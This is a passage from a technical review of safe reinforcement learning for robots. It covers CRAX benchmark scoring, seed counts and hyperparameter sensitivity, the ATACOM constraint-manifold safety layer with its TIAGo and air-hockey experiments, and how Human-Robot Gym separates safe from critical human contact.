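### A cost that grows with depth

In Safety Gym, a robot at the edge of a hazard has the same cost as one at its centre. CRAX scores a round zone without a physical body differently:

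cost = weight × max(0, 1 − distance / radius)

Distance here means the distance from the robot to the centre of the zone. If the radius is 0.4 m, a robot 0.3 m from the centre adds a quarter of the weight at each step, and one at the centre adds the full weight. A robot that drives straight through the middle at a steady speed adds half the weight per step on average. A route that clips the edge therefore adds less than one through the middle, even if both take the same number of steps. A faster crossing still adds less in total, as it does in Safety Gym.

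Square zones add the full weight anywhere inside them. Solid obstacles add a fixed amount for each step of contact, however hard the robot hits them. CRAX sums the costs of all hazards, so a robot that touches two obstacles at once incurs both costs. In Push, only the robot's contacts count, because the block passes through hazards.

Level 1 of Goal has no solid obstacles, and level 1 of Circle has only a boundary. A low cost on either is evidence that the robot stays out of marked areas, but not that it avoids collisions. Tomilin and colleagues show one episode of level 1 of Goal in which PPO, trained on reward alone, went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO steered around most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals.

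The budget is 25 in every task, but episodes last from 200 steps in Reach to 2,000 in Push, Pathway and Velocity. If each unsafe step counted as 1 toward the budget, a robot could be unsafe in 12.5 percent of its steps in Reach but only 1.25 percent in Push.

### What counts as a win

Each method was trained for 500 million steps with each of ten seeds, on every task at every level. The scores are the final policies' average return and cost over 128 test episodes. PPO served as a reference. One of the seven safe methods, PPO-Cost, simply subtracts the cost from the reward.

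A method wins when it has the highest return among those with an average cost below 25. The eight tasks and three levels make 24 contests. The last column below counts the nine contests on Goal, Push and Reach, where all the cost comes from hazards and obstacles:

| Method | Wins out of 24 | Share within budget | Wins on Goal, Push and Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 5 |
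| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 |
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 0 |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 0 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| PPO-Cost | 1 | 50% | 0 |

P3O has the most wins, but seven of its eight wins are on Pathway, Velocity, Height and Lift. FOCOPS has the better record on tasks where the robot has to get around obstacles. P3O could not win at any of the three levels of Push because its costs of 26.7, 26.3 and 25.6 were slightly over budget.

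PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget in 23 of the 24 contests but won only two, partly because a method gets no credit for keeping its cost well below the budget. On level 2 of Goal, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS used nearly the whole budget, with a cost of 24.6, and had a return of 73.3. Unused budget does not explain every loss, however. On level 3 of Push, both methods had costs between 24 and 25, but PPO-Lagrangian's return was 5.8 and FOCOPS's was 40.8.

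Some wins mean little. On level 3 of Lift, P3O won with a return of 0.1 because every other method within budget had a return of 0.0. PPO's two wins came on level 1 of Height and level 2 of Pathway, where even a robot trained on reward alone stayed below the budget of 25, so the budget did not exclude any method.

The strict cut-off at 25 also decides the winner in several comparisons. On level 1 of Goal, FOCOPS had the highest return, 37.2, but lost to PPO-Lagrangian because its cost was 25.1. On level 3 of Reach, CRPO had a higher return than FOCOPS, 140.0 against 125.4, but lost because its cost was 25.0 and the rule requires less than 25. One unit of cost in an episode of 1,000 steps probably matters little for safety, but counting costs up to 26 as safe would give CRPO five wins instead of three and raise its share within budget from 58 to 79 percent. FOCOPS would drop to five wins and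 PPO-Lagrangian to one.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

To find out how many runs are enough, Tomilin and colleagues trained the seven methods and PPO with 20 seeds on every level 1 task. They then calculated 95 percent confidence intervals for the final scores with different numbers of seeds. Averaged over the tasks, half the interval's width was about 90 percent of the mean with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. For a mean return of 50, the interval would run from about 5 to 95 with two seeds, 30 to 70 with three and 39 to 61 with five.

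Using more than five seeds helped only a little on most tasks. The main comparison used ten, which gave about 5 percent on Goal and Circle but still about 30 percent on Push, Lift and Pathway. On the hardest tasks, a run occasionally learns nothing useful, which greatly widens the spread of scores.

Using only a few seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to produce similar scores. A researcher who ran only those three seeds could not have detected this from the scores.

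Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied how often such intervals are wrong. They ran eight standard algorithms on fourteen classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each pair, to get close to the true averages. They then drew small samples from these runs and checked whether the intervals contained the true values. They concluded that a researcher needs at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task to trust the intervals, whereas widely cited papers often use one, three or five. Meeting that standard would take 20 to 50 times more computing. Their result concerns scores averaged over many tasks, so it does not apply directly to a single CRAX task. It does suggest that an interval from ten seeds may be too narrow to trust and, on the hardest tasks, still too wide to separate similar methods.

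*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds for comparing two algorithms, but small numbers remain common. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports averages over three seeds on tasks that include Goal with Point and Car. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) also uses three seeds to compare crash rates in a racing task, and only one to test two important settings. In CRAX, three seeds typically gave an interval of 40 percent either side of the mean. If both methods in a comparison had intervals that wide, the intervals would overlap unless one mean was more than 2.3 times the other.

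### One shared setting reorders the methods

More seeds reduce the effect of chance but can't correct for a setting that suits one method better than another. CRAX took its default settings from Brax, a library whose developers had tuned them for walking and running without constraints. Tomilin and colleagues varied these settings one at a time on level 1 of Goal, Push and Reach, with three seeds and 300 million steps.

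PPO's clip was the setting with the largest effect. PPO calculates the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. With a clip of 0.3, an update gains nothing from pushing that ratio above 1.3 or below 0.7. With a clip of 0.1, the limits are 1.1 and 0.9, so the policy changes more gradually. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O use the clip, but FOCOPS does not.

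Another setting, the entropy coefficient, rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, so that it continues to explore. The results on level 1 of Push, as return and then cost, were:

| Method | Default settings | Clip lowered to 0.1 | Entropy coefficient raised from 0.005 to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 / 24.6 | 81.2 / 24.9 | 70.1 / 25.0 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 / 25.2 | 81.4 / 25.1 | 69.7 / 24.9 |
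| P3O | 34.0 / 25.3 | 82.1 / 25.9 | 74.5 / 25.7 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 / 24.2 | Not applicable | 29.3 / 24.8 |

With the default settings, FOCOPS had by far the highest return. Lowering the clip raised the other three methods' returns to about 81, well above that of FOCOPS and also above the 71.2 that FOCOPS reached with its best setting and longer training. Raising the entropy coefficient moved FOCOPS from first place to last.

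The main comparison used the default clip of 0.3, and three of FOCOPS's six wins came from the three levels of Push. With a clip of 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian would probably have won level 1, because its return was higher and its cost was still below the limit of 25. PPO-PID and P3O would have exceeded that limit. The sweep doesn't show what would have happened on levels 2 and 3. The clip made much less difference on Goal, where the smaller value raised the three methods' returns from about 34 to about 37, enough to match FOCOPS.

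A published ranking therefore reflects each method's settings as well as the method itself. In this case, using the same settings for every method favoured the one that ignores the badly chosen clip. Older rankings may have the same problem. For instance, Kanwar and colleagues tuned SB-TRPO lightly but left its competitors at their library's defaults.

Cost was much less sensitive to the settings than return was. On Goal and Push, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS usually ended within about 1.5 units of the budget across settings. P3O was less dependable and reached a cost of 49.8 in one Reach configuration. PPO-Sauté's results depended heavily on how it discounts its remaining budget. With a discount of 0.95 its costs were 84 to 102, and with 0.999 its costs were low but its return was below zero on Goal and Push.

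*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found Lagrangian methods sensitive to how fast the penalty weight changes. In CRAX, making the weight change ten times faster barely affected PPO-Lagrangian's final cost on Goal and Push, though on Reach it rose from 24.0 to 28.3. These findings seem to conflict but may be compatible, because the 2022 finding concerns swings during training and the CRAX sweep records only final results.

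### Violations during training

Because a win depends only on the final policy, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far each method exceeded the budget during training:

cumulative violation = average over training of max(0, cost − d) / d

A value of 0.5 means that the excess averaged half the budget. Unlike Safety Gym's cost rate, this measure reflects swings in cost. A run that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 scores 0.5, while a run with a steady cost of 25 scores 0. But the measure leaves out all cost within the budget, which is why Ray and colleagues decided against a measure of this kind.

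P3O had the most wins, but it also had the highest cumulative budget violation during training on every task except Circle, among the four methods measured on level 1. On Velocity, its average excess was larger than the budget itself. P3O also learned fastest on average. A researcher who trains only in simulation might accept the violations in exchange for faster learning, but a robot trained this way on physical hardware would commit them in the real world.

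PPO-PID, which is designed to reduce overshoot, exceeded the budget less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either went over, although their final policies had similar scores. On Velocity, three of the four methods went over budget during training but finished within it, so the earlier excess doesn't appear in their final scores.

No method exceeded the budget on Height or Pathway at level 1. Even PPO finished below 25 there, so these tasks test how well a robot can crouch or walk but not whether a method can enforce a limit.

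### Tighter budgets and easier starts

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Its cost rose and fell with the budget in every task. The return fell much more when the budget was lowered from 25 to 15 than it rose when the budget was raised from 25 to 35. One possible reason is that the robot gives up its least useful risks first, so each further cut removes something it needs for the task. They did not vary the budget for any other method, and they did not try a budget of zero.

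They also tried two ways to make the hardest level easier to learn. In one, the robot trained on levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn. In the other, it trained on level 3 with PPO alone, then switched to the safe method halfway through. Both helped on Pathway, where robots trained directly under the constraint were so cautious that they left much of the budget unused. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for Doggo's failure in Safety Gym, that a penalty can discourage a robot from moving before it has learned to walk.

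Neither approach helped on Goal. On Reach, starting from PPO worsened the results, and every method except FOCOPS ended over budget. A policy that has learned to sweep the robot's arm across hazards may be hard to correct.

### Learning from camera images

In all the results so far, the policy receives numbers such as joint positions and lidar-like distances to hazards. Tomilin and colleagues repeated the level 1 tests with colour images of 64 by 64 pixels instead, using PPO and three safe methods (PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS). One camera was on the robot, and another showed it from outside.

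On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, not even PPO, which could ignore safety. Those five include every task with a jointed robot. Part of the reason may be that each policy received only one frame at a time, and a single frame doesn't show how fast a leg is swinging.

On Goal, Push and Circle, every method earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with the usual readings, and even less with the outside camera. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block. The safe methods also stayed within the budget less reliably, and their scores varied more between seeds. A method that is safe when given exact distances to every hazard may therefore become unsafe when it has to find the hazards in an image. PPO also fails on most of these tasks, so much of the difficulty probably comes from learning from images rather than from the constraint.

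### Speed

CRAX runs on MJX, a version of the MuJoCo physics engine for GPUs and similar chips. MJX is fast because it simulates thousands of copies of a scene at once. When it simulates only one copy, it can be ten times slower than ordinary MuJoCo, according to MuJoCo's documentation.

In a comparison on the same machine, Safety-Gymnasium was faster with few copies, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second with the humanoid and about 1 million on two simpler tasks, which is 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's best. The full set of CRAX experiments took two weeks on one GPU. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year. (In the abstract of an earlier version, Tomilin and colleagues claimed a speed-up of about 100 times and tested six methods.)

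Off-policy methods, which reuse old data, gain less from this design. A full run on Reach took 41 minutes with an off-policy method and 13 minutes with PPO. The off-policy version of the Lagrangian method stayed within budget on all four tasks where it was tested.

Running so many copies can make the cost harder to estimate. CRAX collects data from 2,048 copies in stretches of eight steps, while an episode of Goal lasts 1,000. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, point out that when stretches are this short, the policy may change many times before any episode ends, so an episode's total cost comes partly from older policies. If all the copies start together, each batch also covers only a small part of an episode, perhaps one with few hazards nearby. They propose starting the copies at different points in the episode so that each batch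 includes data from all parts of it. CRAX applies the budget per step, which is 25 / 1,000 = 0.025 in Goal, so it doesn't have to wait for complete episodes, but that alone would not correct for an unrepresentative batch. Lim and Yoo did not test CRAX, so the size of any error there is unknown.

Other fast suites like CRAX include Lim and Yoo's GPU version of Safety Gym and *mjx-safety-gym*, a Python package on PyPI.

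### What CRAX leaves out

The Goal and Push tasks in CRAX have more goals and denser hazards than the Safety-Gymnasium originals, so scores from the two are not comparable. To check that the simulators agree, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian in both on the same speed-limit task with the four-legged Ant. In both, the return levelled off near 3,000 and the cost hovered around 25. Training in CRAX reached these values in about half as many steps. The task has no obstacles, so the check doesn't cover collisions with them, and the two engines calculate contacts differently.

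The experiments also leave out methods that learn a model of the world and plan with it. *SafeDojo* (2026), a recent example, trains a robot's policy inside a learned video simulation. On one benchmark, it raised the share of attempts that were both safe and successful by 8.25 percentage points over the best alternative. CRAX has no comparable result, and no results for multiple robots sharing a space.

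The original version of the MJX physics engine can't compute contact between a cylinder and a sphere, a box or a mesh, according to MuJoCo's documentation. CRAX's Point robot is a sphere, so a designer who wants it to collide with a round pillar has to build the pillar from another shape. Other mesh collisions work but are slow when the shapes are detailed, and the recommended limit is about 32 corners when two meshes collide. A newer version of MJX supports every shape and handles meshes fully.

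## TIAGo tasks: counting collisions throughout training

The only arm in the CRAX comparison has two actuators and moves in a plane. Liu and colleagues trained a simulated TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with two arms, to work close to furniture, another robot and a person. They scored safety by counting collisions and other damaging events from the first training step to the last, rather than by averaging a cost.

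They tested a method called ATACOM, short for Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold, on four tasks:

- In the table task, the arm has to reach a target just above a table.
- In the shelf task, it has to reach a target inside a shelf.
- In the navigation task, the robot drives to a random goal while a second robot, a Fetch, crosses the room without paying attention to it.
- In the person task, the robot carries an upright cup of water to a target while a person moves around the same table.

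### Thirty-four constraints and nine points

In the table and shelf tasks, the policy sets the speeds of the arm's joints 30 times a second, and 34 constraints apply at every step. They keep the arm away from the furniture, the ground and the rest of the robot, and keep the joints within their limits.

To protect the furniture, Liu and colleagues apply their signed-distance test at nine points along the arm:

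cᵢ = δᵢ − dᵢ ≤ 0

Here dᵢ is the distance from point i to the furniture and δᵢ is the minimum allowed distance for that point. If the minimum is 10 cm and the point is 12 cm away, c is −2 cm and the constraint holds.

The minimum distance also has to be large enough to prevent collisions with the parts of the arm between the points. Suppose two points lie 20 cm apart on the centre line of a straight link with a radius of 5 cm. A shelf corner that touches the link halfway between them is √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 cm from each point, so a minimum of 10 cm would allow the collision.

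The distances come from a neural network called ReDSDF. It takes a position in space and, for an object with joints, the object's current pose, and outputs the distance from that position to the object. An alternative is to model the object as a set of spheres, but a person or a shelf needs many spheres, and computation grows quadratically with their number. ATACOM also requires calculating how each joint speed would change each distance, which is possible because the network is smooth. But the network only estimates the distance, so an error can make an unsafe position look safe.

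### How ATACOM changes an action

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues leaves an action alone until it predicts a violation. ATACOM reduces movement towards a limit gradually as the robot gets closer. It does this in five steps:

1. It gives each constraint a *slack variable*, μ, an extra number that represents the room left before the limit. This turns the inequality c ≤ 0 into an equation.
2. The combinations of robot position and slack that satisfy all the equations form a surface, the *constraint manifold*. Every point on it is safe.
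3. At the robot's current point, ATACOM finds the directions that run along the surface. These make up the *tangent space*, and the policy's action becomes a movement in these directions.
4. If an obstacle is moving, the surface moves too. ATACOM adds a command that compensates for this.
5. A straight step along a curved surface ends slightly off it. A *correction term* steers the robot back.

In symbols, the command a and the change in slack are

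[a, change in μ] = N × α − J⁺ × F − K × J⁺ × e

where α is the policy's action and N contains the tangent directions. J contains the slopes of the equations with respect to each command and each slack variable, and J⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest change that has a required effect. F is how fast the constraints would change if the robot did nothing, e is the distance from the surface in terms of the equations, and K sets the strength of the correction.

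The simplest case is a robot on a line with a wall at q = 0. The robot has to stay where q is negative, so the constraint is q ≤ 0. One of the slack variables that Liu and colleagues consider is exponential:

q + exp(βμ) = 0

An exponential is always positive, so q is negative everywhere on this curve. The slope of the left-hand side is 1 with respect to q and β × exp(βμ) with respect to μ. The second slope equals −βq, because exp(βμ) = −q. ATACOM takes the action that would move the robot at full speed and removes the part that points off the curve. The share of the action that remains is

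1 − 1 / (1 + β²q²) = β²q² / (1 + β²q²)

With β = 10, the robot moves at 99% of its commanded speed when it is 1 m from the wall, 50% at 10 cm and 1% at 1 cm. At 1 cm, a command of 1 m/s therefore moves it at about 1 cm/s.

In continuous time, the robot would never reach the wall, but a real controller works in steps. With 30 steps a second and a commanded speed of 1 m/s, a robot with β = 10 covers at most a sixth of the remaining distance in each step. With β = 100, it still moves at 86 percent of the commanded speed when it is 2.5 cm from the wall, so the next step takes it 2.9 cm, past the wall. A higher β leaves the policy more freedom but needs a faster controller.

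To see how the compensation works, suppose the wall in the same example moves towards the robot at 0.5 m/s while the policy commands 1 m/s towards the wall, again with β = 10. At 10 cm from the wall, the robot still advances at 0.25 m/s. At 1 cm, it backs away at 0.485 m/s, so the gap closes at only 0.015 m/s.

The original version of ATACOM used ½μ² in place of the exponential. Both μ and −μ then fit the same position, but the tangent points in opposite directions at those two values. The same action could therefore move the robot towards the wall or away from it, depending on the sign of μ, which isn't part of the policy's input.

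The exponential version has a different drawback, which is that it can slow the robot even far from any obstacle. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a third version, SoftCorner. Their Equation 8 defines it as

c + (1/β) × log(1 − exp(βμ)) = 0

The plus sign must be a mistake. The logarithm is negative wherever it is defined, so c would have to be positive, and every point on the surface would be unsafe. With a minus sign, every point is safe, and the remaining share of the action is s² / (1 + s²), where s = exp(β × distance) − 1. For β = 10, this gives 1.00 at 1 m, 0.75 at 0.1 m and 0.01 at 0.01 m, so the robot keeps more of its speed until it is close to the wall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) gives a later formulation that leads to the same s, which supports the minus sign.

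Because a wheeled robot can't move sideways, ATACOM also uses a model of how forward speed and turning rate change the robot's position and heading. If a wall is straight ahead, forward speed reduces the clearance, so ATACOM limits it. ATACOM doesn't limit forward speed when the robot drives parallel to the wall, because it has no immediate effect on the clearance.

### What the termination count measures

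In the arm tasks, an episode lasts up to 500 steps, or about 17 seconds. The robot earns more reward the closer its hand gets to the target position and orientation, and it loses reward for large actions. A collision ends the episode with a penalty of 1,000. Over 2 million training steps, Liu and colleagues count every episode that ends early because of a collision or joint-limit violation.

Each collision therefore counts once, however long the contact would have lasted, whereas Safety Gym adds cost for every step of contact. The count also includes joint-limit violations, so it doesn't show how often the arm hit the furniture.

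The number of episodes depends on how soon the robot crashes. Over 2 million steps, a robot that crashes at step 50 of every episode has 40,000 episodes and 40,000 terminations, while one that crashes at step 400 has 5,000 of each. The termination count correctly shows that the first robot does eight times as much damage for the same amount of training, but it doesn't show that both robots crash in every episode. Liu and colleagues also report the average episode length, so readers can calculate the share of episodes that end in a crash. If there were 500 terminations and the average length was 400 steps, 500 of 5,000 episodes, or 10 percent, ended in damage.

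### Results against three baselines

Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with three alternatives:

- Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is a standard off-policy method that encourages varied actions. It has no built-in knowledge of the constraints.
- SafeLayer is the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. Learning the constraints from data proved very difficult in these tasks, so Liu and colleagues gave it the same constraint functions as ATACOM.
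- A hand-written controller moves straight towards the target. They tested it alone and with ATACOM correcting its actions.

They chose the learning rates for each task with five seeds, then ran the best settings with 25 seeds. Many of the earlier comparisons used only two or three. However, they present the results only as box plots.

On the table and shelf tasks, the policy trained with ATACOM did best overall. The hand-written controller with ATACOM often got stuck because joint limits and the shape of the shelf blocked the direct route. A learned policy can learn to move the arm away from the target first.

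In the navigation task, ATACOM had far fewer collisions than the other learned policies and ended closer to the goal. SafeLayer did much worse here than among fixed obstacles. Since it intervenes only when a constraint is about to be violated, it needs a wide safety margin around a moving robot, which makes the task harder.

But the hand-written controller with ATACOM beat the learned policy in this task. A moving obstacle doesn't block a route for long, so a robot that heads straight for its goal rarely gets stuck. The protection came from ATACOM and the known constraints, not from learning.

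The comparison with SAC partly reflects the different information each method is given. ATACOM starts with the distance to every obstacle and a model of how the robot moves, while SAC has to learn from penalties which positions are dangerous. The comparison with SafeLayer is fairer because it uses the same constraint functions as ATACOM.

### Carrying a cup near a person

For the person task, Liu and colleagues used a motion-capture system, which tracks a body's position with cameras, to record someone moving near a table. The recording has about 18,000 data points, and each episode starts at a random place in it. The person never reacts to the robot. ReDSDF supplies the distance from the robot to the person's body in each pose.

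Over 2 million training steps, the robot averaged 9.2 ± 8.11 collisions. If the task runs at 30 steps a second like the arm tasks, training covers 18.5 hours of simulated movement, with about one collision every two hours. The spread is almost as large as the mean, so some runs had far fewer collisions than others.

The finished policies did less well at the task itself. In a test of 10,000 steps, they ended 0.14 ± 0.02 m from the target on average and spilled the water in 4 ± 3.16 episodes. If each episode lasted 500 steps, the test had 20 episodes, and about one in five ended in a spill.

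Liu and colleagues ran no baselines on this task, arguing that the other methods had already done worse on easier tasks and that more runs would waste computing time and energy. That is reasonable, but it means there are no collision counts for SafeLayer or for the hand-written controller with ATACOM. Given the navigation result, the count for the hand-written controller would have been particularly useful.

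### Trials on the physical robot

Liu and colleagues then transferred policies from the simulator to a physical TIAGo++. ATACOM stayed active, and motion capture tracked the objects and the person.

In 25 shelf trials, the robot had to reach two objects in turn and keep its hand within 10 cm of each for two seconds. It had no collisions, took about 6.5 seconds per object, and had a reported success rate of 90 percent for each object. Since 90 percent of 25 is 22.5, the rate must be rounded or based on a different number of attempts.

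In another 25 trials, the robot delivered a cup while a person looked at a phone and reached for something on the table. The cup contained sugar instead of water. There were no collisions, the average minimum distance between robot and person was 0.185 ± 0.021 m, and 96 percent of the trials ended without a spill.

Based on these results, Liu and colleagues describe the shelf policy as "100% safe" and say that the robot in the person task succeeds slightly less often to ensure the same level of safety. This is correct for the trials but too strong as a prediction, because a policy with a collision rate of several percent could also complete 25 trials without a collision. The same method had collisions during training, even in a simulator that provided exact positions.

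The physical trials also had unusually good conditions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs perfect perception, for example from motion capture, and a controller that follows commands accurately. An engineer has to specify every constraint in advance, and ATACOM will not stop the arm from hitting a chair that is missing from them. The person in the trials was told to ignore the robot, whereas people usually make some effort to avoid one.

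Their claim of "state-of-the-art" performance is also hard to judge because they compared their method with only three baselines and did not test CPO, a Lagrangian method or a control barrier function. Later papers by some of the same researchers added some of the missing comparisons.

### A proof and its conditions

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues prove that a robot on the constraint manifold stays on it and that one close to it returns. If errors in the robot's model are bounded, so are the constraint violations. The proof requires that the constraints have no sudden jumps and that some command within the motors' limits satisfies all the equations at every moment. The robot also can't have more constraints at their limits than independent commands, so a robot with two commands could lose the guarantee when it is near three obstacles at once.

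A limit on position alone fails for a robot that can't change speed instantly, since it may already be moving too fast to stop. The method therefore adds the approach speed to the constraint, so that the permitted speed falls as the robot nears an obstacle. For example, if the permitted speed is twice the distance per second, a robot 10 cm from a wall may approach at up to 0.2 m/s.

To test how much ATACOM depends on knowing how obstacles move, they sent a point robot with a hand-written policy through groups of obstacles. An episode counted as a success if the robot reached its target in time without a collision. The success rates over 1,000 episodes, with obstacles that moved in circles, were:

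| Obstacles | Their top speed relative to the robot's | Exact velocities | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 99% | 87% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 10 | 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

With ten fast obstacles, the robot failed in 13 percent of episodes even when it knew their exact velocities. Some obstacles were faster than the robot, and sometimes no available command could avoid all of them. When the robot had to estimate the velocities, the failure rate rose to 42 percent. A task involving a person would have the same problem without motion capture, because the robot would have to estimate how fast an arm or head was moving.

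In a separate test with a small flying robot, ATACOM was safer than a control barrier function and handled disturbances better. It also needed less computation for each action, although this saved only seven minutes in a five-hour training run.

### Air hockey and training on a physical robot

The 2024 experiments also include simulated air hockey, where a KUKA arm with seven joints has to hit a puck into a goal without striking the table. The 21 constraints cover joint positions, the edges and height of the table, and the height of the wrist and elbow. The safety measure is the share of training episodes in which the robot violates at least one constraint. Unlike the TIAGo count, this share doesn't rise just because episodes are shorter and more of them fit into training.

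With an accurate model of the robot's speed limits, the violation rate was 0.1 percent over five runs of 3 million steps. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues attribute the remaining violations mainly to the control rate of 50 steps a second and to errors in following commands. Violations increased when the model overestimated the robot's maximum speed, because the robot couldn't carry out ATACOM's commands.

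The researchers then continued the training on a physical robot, a step the 2022 study did not include. A policy that scored in 87 percent of simulated attempts succeeded in 12 percent of real ones. After 3,000 more episodes on the physical robot, which took about 24 hours, its success rate was 71 percent. A conventional planner succeeded in 30 percent of attempts but hit the puck faster. The largest violation stayed close to zero in tests run every 500 episodes. This is stronger evidence for safe learning than the TIAGo trials, where the policies had finished learning before they were used on the robot.

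### Learning the constraints from collisions

Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need to write the safety constraints in advance. Their method, D-ATACOM, still uses a model of the robot's movement but learns from experience which states lead to violations. A network estimates the total future violation from each state:

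V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ × max(0, k(sₜ)) ]

Here k is positive when the robot breaks a safety rule and grows with the size of the violation. The network predicts an average and a spread. ATACOM constrains the average of the worst predicted outcomes, so it is more cautious where the prediction is uncertain. The limit on this average adjusts during training to keep violations within a set budget. A separate memory keeps examples of failures, which safe experience would otherwise gradually replace as the robot becomes safer.

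One test is a harder version of the TIAGo navigation task, in which the Fetch robot also waves its arm in a figure of eight and TIAGo can observe the position of its hand but not of its other joints. The cost at each step is the amount by which the distance falls short of a safety margin, so a deep intrusion has a higher cost than a slight one. Günster and colleagues report the return, the total cost and the largest violation. Over 25 seeds, they compare D-ATACOM with four constrained methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and a Lagrangian version of SAC.

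D-ATACOM did best on both safety and the task, and it was the only method that learned to move out of the other robot's way. All methods had a budget of zero, so this test is more demanding than the 2022 comparison with SAC. Günster and colleagues suggest that the Lagrangian methods got stuck because a detour first moves the robot away from its goal.

The advantage was smaller in air hockey with a three-jointed arm. D-ATACOM was safer than the constrained baselines but learned more slowly and had a lower final return. It often failed to hit pucks near the edge of the table, where a strong shot requires the robot to leave the permitted area. On a task with a pole balanced on a cart, it needed a budget of 40, while the other methods used 5, because with a budget of 5 it only kept the pole upright and stayed in place.

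D-ATACOM also loses part of ATACOM's appeal, because a robot has to enter unsafe states to learn that they are unsafe. Günster and colleagues therefore don't recommend using it to train a physical robot from scratch. The method can't yet handle air hockey with a seven-jointed robot either.

### The robot air hockey challenge

A public competition in 2023 compared ATACOM with a wider set of controllers. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams submitted controllers for three tasks: hitting the puck into a goal, defending against a shot and moving the puck into a good position. The organisers tested the controllers on a simulator with disturbances that the teams' own version didn't have.

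An episode adds 3 penalty points if the robot's hand leaves the permitted area, 2 if a joint exceeds its position limit and 1 if a joint moves too fast. Slow computation adds between 0.5 and 2. Each type of violation counts at most once per episode. A total of up to 500 points makes a controller "deployable", and controllers in that group rank by task score alone. Some of the results were:

| Controller | Penalty points | Task score |
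|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | 327.5 | 73.8 |
| Air-HocKIT | 341.0 | 66.2 |
| SpaceR | 221.0 | 34.4 |
| Organisers' conventional controller | 352.5 | 28.5 |
| Organisers' ATACOM controller | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| Kalash Jain | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| RL3_polimi | 920.0 | 41.0 |

ATACOM had about a tenth of the winner's penalty points, but its task score was well under half the winner's. The difference in safety did not count in the ranking, because both had fewer than 500 penalty points. The only controller in the table with no penalty points hardly ever succeeded. The winner relied mostly on conventional planning and used learning for parts of the problem, such as predicting the puck's movement.

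A controller that used ATACOM could still break many rules. RL3_polimi used it for some of its skills and had 920 points, placing it below the deployable group. Liu, Günster and colleagues blame the team's other skills, which followed tuned rules and failed in unfamiliar situations.

The penalty total doesn't show which violations occurred. ATACOM's 33 points could come from 11 episodes in which the hand left the permitted area or 33 in which a joint moved too fast. The challenge also scored only finished controllers, so its results don't cover violations during training. When the organisers later ran the top three on physical robots, they added another safety layer, partly because delays of about 40 milliseconds could make movements that were safe in simulation unsafe on the robots.

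### Later versions

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) places ATACOM after a large pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Spheres cover the critical parts of the robot's body, and ATACOM keeps each sphere far enough from obstacles. The pretrained model needs no information about the constraints, but someone still has to define them.

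In the one-dimensional example, ATACOM has a side effect: it slows movement away from the wall as much as movement towards it. With β = 10 and a command of 1 m/s, a robot 1 cm from the wall takes about a second to retreat to 10 cm, compared with 0.09 seconds at full speed. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with a new version, ATACOM-DC, which scales down only the actions that move towards the constraint, so a robot close to an obstacle can move away at full speed.

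## Human-Robot Gym: when contact with a person counts as unsafe

In the TIAGo cup-carrying task, every collision with the person counted against the robot. That rule doesn't suit a robot that hands people tools, because a handover can involve touching someone's hand. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023), in *Human-Robot Gym*, built a benchmark that separates permitted contact with a person from critical contact. Its simulator has a true-or-false signal for each of three events:

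- a static collision, in which the robot hits a fixed part of its surroundings
- a safe human contact
- a critical human contact

The Human-Robot Gym paper gives no speed at which contact becomes critical. The earlier *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) has a clearer rule, which counts a collision as safe if the robot has already stopped when the person touches it. For handovers, the benchmark also permits contact at up to 5 mm/s.

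Speed matters so much because a moving robot's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

If the part of the arm that hits someone has an effective mass of 4 kg, its kinetic energy is 2 joules at 1 m/s and 0.00005 joules at 5 mm/s, which is 40,000 times less. A stationary arm has no kinetic energy, so any contact force comes from the person's own movement, and the person can usually pull back.

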